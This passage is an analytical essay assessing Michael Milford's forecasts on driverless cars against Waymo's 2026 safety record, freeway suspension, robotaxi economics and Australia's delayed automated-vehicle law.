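This is hard to reconcile with Milford's 2025 statement to Drive that mine sites had the only "large-scale commercially enduring deployment" of what many would consider autonomous vehicles. The largest Australian mining fleet that Drive mentions, BHP's, had 367 autonomous trucks in 2023. Waymo now clearly operates on a large scale, but it is less certain whether its deployment is commercially enduring, since it drives nearly half its miles without a passenger and recently borrowed $5 billion to expand. Milford told Cranenburgh in 2021 that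 companies needed both near-perfect performance and a big enough payoff to justify the cost of development, and that "one can't really compensate for the other".

The evidence on crashes is good. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

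Over the first 220 million of those miles, Waymo reports 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 47. That implies about 3 serious crashes instead of about 50. Even if Waymo was lucky and the usual number would be 9, that is still far below 50. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker, because at the human rate used earlier you would expect only about three in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison.

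Waymo produces these figures itself, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed and that the company reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. A bigger limitation is that, according to Quartz, the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads, and about 90% of the first 220 million miles came from Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is rare. Waymo has good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on those roads, but it has not shown that they can drive in all the conditions that humans do, which was Milford's complaint in 2019.

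### Why Waymo left the freeways

Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, so the results are weak evidence of how safe the cars are on freeways, where the company had its most visible trouble in 2026.

Waymo first paused freeway rides in May, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). One passenger wrote in a post that the car had "blasted through cones" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). In June Waymo filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. The recall covered nearly 3,800 vehicles (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*). Waymo updated the software and began returning to freeways in late July.

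The update did not solve the problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continue. The American network ABC News reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists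 at the wheel.

The suspension was still in place on 23 November, when Talking Michigan Transportation's *The privacy dilemma when we’re on the road* discussed it. California will lift its ban only once Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, and has given no timetable.

Waymo said the construction zone incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not count against it in a comparison of crashes, however close the cars came to workers. The three cars in the same closure are an example of how cars that share software can repeat a mistake.

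Milford's 2021 proposal to share information about changes to the road might help with construction zones. The ZOE2 team tested a version of this idea in simulation, comparing a car that received radio messages about a lane closure with one that did not. The car that received messages was much more likely to change lanes successfully and needed a human to take over less often, but it was just as likely to crash.

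## Milford's forecasts and how they have held up

Milford has commented on when driverless cars might arrive for about ten years but has rarely named a date. The main exception is a 2024 forecast that they were at least five or ten years away.

### The forecasts in order

In *The Race For Driverless Cars*, the earliest of these articles (around 2016, republished by SBS), Milford and Roberts gave an economic reason to expect driverless cars. They pointed out that drivers account for a large share of operating costs, so companies had "an enormous commercial motivation" to replace them. They did not say when this would happen. In his February 2018 Conversation article, Milford denied that the technology was close to deployment.

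In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have a million driverless cars on the road by the end of 2020. According to Roads Online, he said they would be Level 5 "without a geofence", meaning they could drive anywhere. That year, as the Queensland road trip was ending, Milford said "nobody actually knows for sure" when such cars would be commonplace. He told CarAdvice's *Teaching machines how to drive* that people now accepted it might take "many, many years", and that some technologies never arrive at all.

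Musk was wrong by a wide margin. Tesla did not offer rides without an employee on board until January 2026, and even Waymo had only about 4,000 cars that October, while Musk had promised about a million. Milford was right that nobody knew, although that is a much easier claim to get right than a specific forecast.

In April 2021 Milford told Cranenburgh that the arrival date of fully automated cars was a "trillion dollar question". Around December 2022, soon after Ford and Volkswagen closed their self-driving company Argo AI, he gave SBS his fullest argument for why that date was so hard to predict.

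Milford gave his numerical forecast around June 2024. In Cardinal's *‘May or may not ever happen’*, published by the motoring site Drive, he said passenger cars that need no human intervention or supervision were likely "at least five or 10 years away", which would put them in 2029 or 2034 at the earliest. He added that they "may or may not ever happen".

Drive printed the forecast again in March 2025, but introduced it as a forecast about "widespread deployment", a phrase not in Milford's original quotation. His remark that mine sites had the only large-scale, lasting deployment also appears in both articles, so it dates from 2024. The later article adds one new prediction, in which Milford said he strongly suspected there would be more robotaxis and more driver assistance in five years.

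Milford was also a guest on two podcasts in 2025. *Driving Change* (2025), a June episode of The Random Sample, was about how close people were to letting go of the wheel. *Getting up to speed with autonomous vehicles* (2025), from October, covered how advanced the technology was and whether there was demand for it. Neither episode's published description includes a forecast. Milford does not seem to have made a new forecast in 2026, so the 2024 figure is the latest to test.

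### The argument of late 2022

Milford did not present his remarks to SBS as a formal argument, but they fit together as one:

1. The technical problems proved much harder than people had hoped, so progress slowed.
2. The economic case became less clear. In 2017 people talked about a $7 trillion market, but by 2022 they were wondering whether driverless cars were economically viable at all.
3. Regulation must protect the public from irresponsible companies without being so strict that it keeps useful technology out of Australia.
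4. So nobody can say definitively that driverless cars will become widespread, or that they won't.

SBS supplied most of the supporting examples. Argo AI had closed, the delivery company Nuro had laid off 20% of its workers, and Hyundai-backed Motional had announced lay-offs. Milford had some connection to these events through his team's work for Ford.

The conclusion is quite weak, because even someone who thought driverless cars had a 90% chance of becoming widespread could accept it, as 90% is not definite. The third premise is about what regulation should do, so it only adds to the uncertainty if governments might get the balance wrong.

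### Did progress stay slow?

The first premise is a fair account of the years up to 2022, as Musk's missed deadline shows, but it describes the following years poorly. When Milford spoke to SBS, Waymo served parts of San Francisco and Phoenix, and Cruise's cars had driven more than 965,000 km without a driver. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven roughly 450 times that distance without a driver. Waymo's suspension from freeways shows that hard technical problems remain, but the service still grew quickly.

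Others now sound much more certain than Milford did. Zheng wrote in July 2026 as if the arrival of autonomous driving were settled and asked only how well prepared Australia is for it, though the same article describes the failures in the Queensland Tesla trial. Zheng also quoted Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March that self-driving cars had reached their "ChatGPT moment". Huang's company sells technology for these cars, so his statement is weaker evidence than Waymo's record.

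Milford's conclusion is partly out of date. Driverless cars have "happened" in the sense that the public rides in them every day, but it is still unclear whether they will become widespread, particularly in Australia.

### Do driverless cars pay?

Milford has become more doubtful about the economics of self-driving cars. In 2016 he thought companies would want the technology because it would save them money on drivers. In 2024 he told Cardinal it could be argued that the biggest challenge "isn't technical, it's economic", because no company seemed close to earning enough to justify its research and development costs. He added that most projects around the world were still trials and might not last.

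General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise's robotaxis six months later fits this view, but Waymo has kept expanding. It plans to start a service in Singapore by 2028, according to Reuters' *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Singapore in 2028* (2026), and is preparing to launch one in Germany, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The Star's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) describes such taxis as "already booming" in the United States and China. This growth suggests that investors expect driverless taxis to become profitable eventually, but it doesn't show that they are profitable now.

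Milford's economic argument also has a gap, because he compares a company's returns with development costs it has already paid. Suppose a company spent $20 billion on development, and its taxis now bring in $500 million a year more than they cost to run. Recovering the $20 billion would take 40 years, so the investment was a bad one, but the company would still lose money by shutting the service down. Driverless taxis could therefore become widespread without ever repaying their development costs. Milford's point matters more to companies that have yet to spend the money, and to investors deciding whether to fund further expansion.

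### Australia's delayed law

Australian law still assumes that every car has a human driver. Companies can run trials under state and territory rules, but they can't offer a regular driverless service on public roads. The planned Automated Vehicle Safety Law would change this by making a corporation responsible for the safety of each automated driving system for as long as it is in use. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles*, the corporation would need certification, and a new regulator would oversee it. These rules would partly meet Milford's aim of protecting the public from irresponsible companies.

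In February 2022, ministers agreed to develop the law, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *2024–27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan*. Later that year, SBS reported that it was due in 2026. In April 2025, the law firm HSF Kramer still expected it in 2026 (*Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia*, 2025). That November, ministers agreed to allow conditional deployment in selected locations from 2027, with the rest of the country to follow as soon as practical (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2025). Their May 2026 communiqué does not mention automated vehicles (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2026).

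In October 2026 Tesla told a parliamentary inquiry that the law was now expected to start in 2029, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). Tesla was asking the government to move faster, so it had a reason to stress the delay. If Tesla's date is right, the law is still two to three years away, although in late 2022 it was expected in three to four years.

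The delay seems to be political. Miller (2026), in *Driving Automation in Australia*, interviewed Megan Sharkey, who had recently left the New South Wales transport department after six years of work on the national rules. Sharkey said the states had reviewed a final draft, but a minister needed to make it a priority. She thought the remaining steps could take "six months or three years".

Milford worried that strict regulation would keep companies away, but so far the lack of a law has been the bigger obstacle. In early 2026 Waymo was negotiating to test its cars in Australia as soon as that year, according to Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia*. Waymo told The Sizzle in February that it had no "specific plans or a timeline" to share. By October its service was available in London and Tokyo. Miller thinks Australia's slow approach to regulation is partly why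 the country is low on Waymo's list, which is plausible, though Waymo has not given that as a reason.

Tesla's supervised system did not have to wait for the new law. Sharkey said that Tesla worked closely with her department to find a "grey zone" in what counts as driver control. The company argued that drivers are still in control if they must pay attention and touch the wheel every so often. The new law might not have made much difference to Tesla's system, because the National Transport Commission is designing its reforms for Levels 3 to 5. The reforms would not cover Level 2 cars, which are the subject of Milford's concern that a supervising driver could hardly intervene in time.

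Australia could still end up with rules that discourage self-driving companies. The Transport Workers Union wants humans to keep 95% of transport jobs early in the rollout, and at least 85% later on. A rule like this would remove most of the saving on drivers that Milford and Roberts identified as the commercial motive.

### What changed in Milford's view

Milford's emphasis seems to have shifted from technical to economic problems. Around 2019, iMOVE asked him what the hardest part of the switch to autonomous vehicles would be, and he said it was solving "the core technological problems". In 2024, on much the same question, he said the biggest challenge was arguably economic. The closures and lay-offs in between give an obvious reason for the change, but the shift was only partial. In 2021 he had already said that companies needed both near-perfect performance and a big payoff, and in 2024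 he still thought making the cars at least as reliable as human drivers was a challenge.

Other apparent changes come from differences in the questions. In 2019 Milford said nobody knew when driverless cars would arrive, and in 2024 he said they were at least five or ten years away. He may not have become more confident, since "at least" only sets a minimum and Drive was writing specifically about Australia. His 2025 comment about the Tesla video concerned the safety of a supervised car on a public road, so we can't infer from it whether he had changed his forecast.

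Milford has consistently declined to say with certainty whether self-driving cars will succeed or fail. He told SBS that the technology was "definitely not dead", and he continues to argue for its benefits, especially for people who cannot drive.

### Can the forecasts be proved wrong?

Milford said that driverless cars "may or may not ever happen". Nothing could disprove this, and it is true of almost any technology that does not exist yet. He made other claims in the same interview that can be checked.

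Milford's clearest forecast is the minimum of five years. If a company opens a driverless passenger service in Australia before mid-2029, he will have been too pessimistic, at least on the plain meaning of his words. The ministers' plan for 2027 makes this a real possibility. If the forecast is about widespread deployment, as Drive later put it, a few taxis in one part of Sydney would not contradict it. The two readings could be many years apart. Drive reports a federal research bureau's estimate that Level 4 passenger cars could begin to appear in Australia between 2026 and 2031, but that highly or fully automated cars would not make up about half of new vehicles until 2046.

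Milford also told Drive that driverless vehicles were "more feasible" in retirement villages, at airports and in remote regions. Drive's 2025 headline referred to "the first places you're likely to see" them, but Milford did not say that these places would come first. The headline's prediction has done badly overseas, where the largest services run on ordinary city streets. Milford's 2018 suggestion that companies could start in city centres has held up better.

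It is too early to judge Milford's prediction in Australia. La Trobe University in Melbourne tested an autonomous bus around its campus for six months in 2018, and the company involved said the technology was ready for similar places. Eight years later, automated vehicles are still not in general use on Australia's public roads. The prediction, as Drive reported it, will have failed if Waymo opens in Sydney before any retirement village has a permanent service.

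Milford gave Tesla's approach a "small but non-zero chance" of becoming fully viable. That chance looks higher now that Tesla runs some unsupervised rides in Austin and has started rolling out the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has not yet shown that the approach works at scale.

Nothing has since contradicted Milford's five-to-ten-year forecast, which Cardinal presents as being about Level 5 cars in Australia. A more serious objection is that driverless taxis spread in other countries while he remained cautious. But if the forecast covered every driverless service in the world, it would have been false from the start, because Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in 2024.

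This defence doesn't apply to Milford's other remarks, because he was talking about the whole world when he said that most projects were trials and that no company was close to earning an adequate return. Waymo has since grown beyond a trial, but it is still unknown whether it will ever earn back its development costs.
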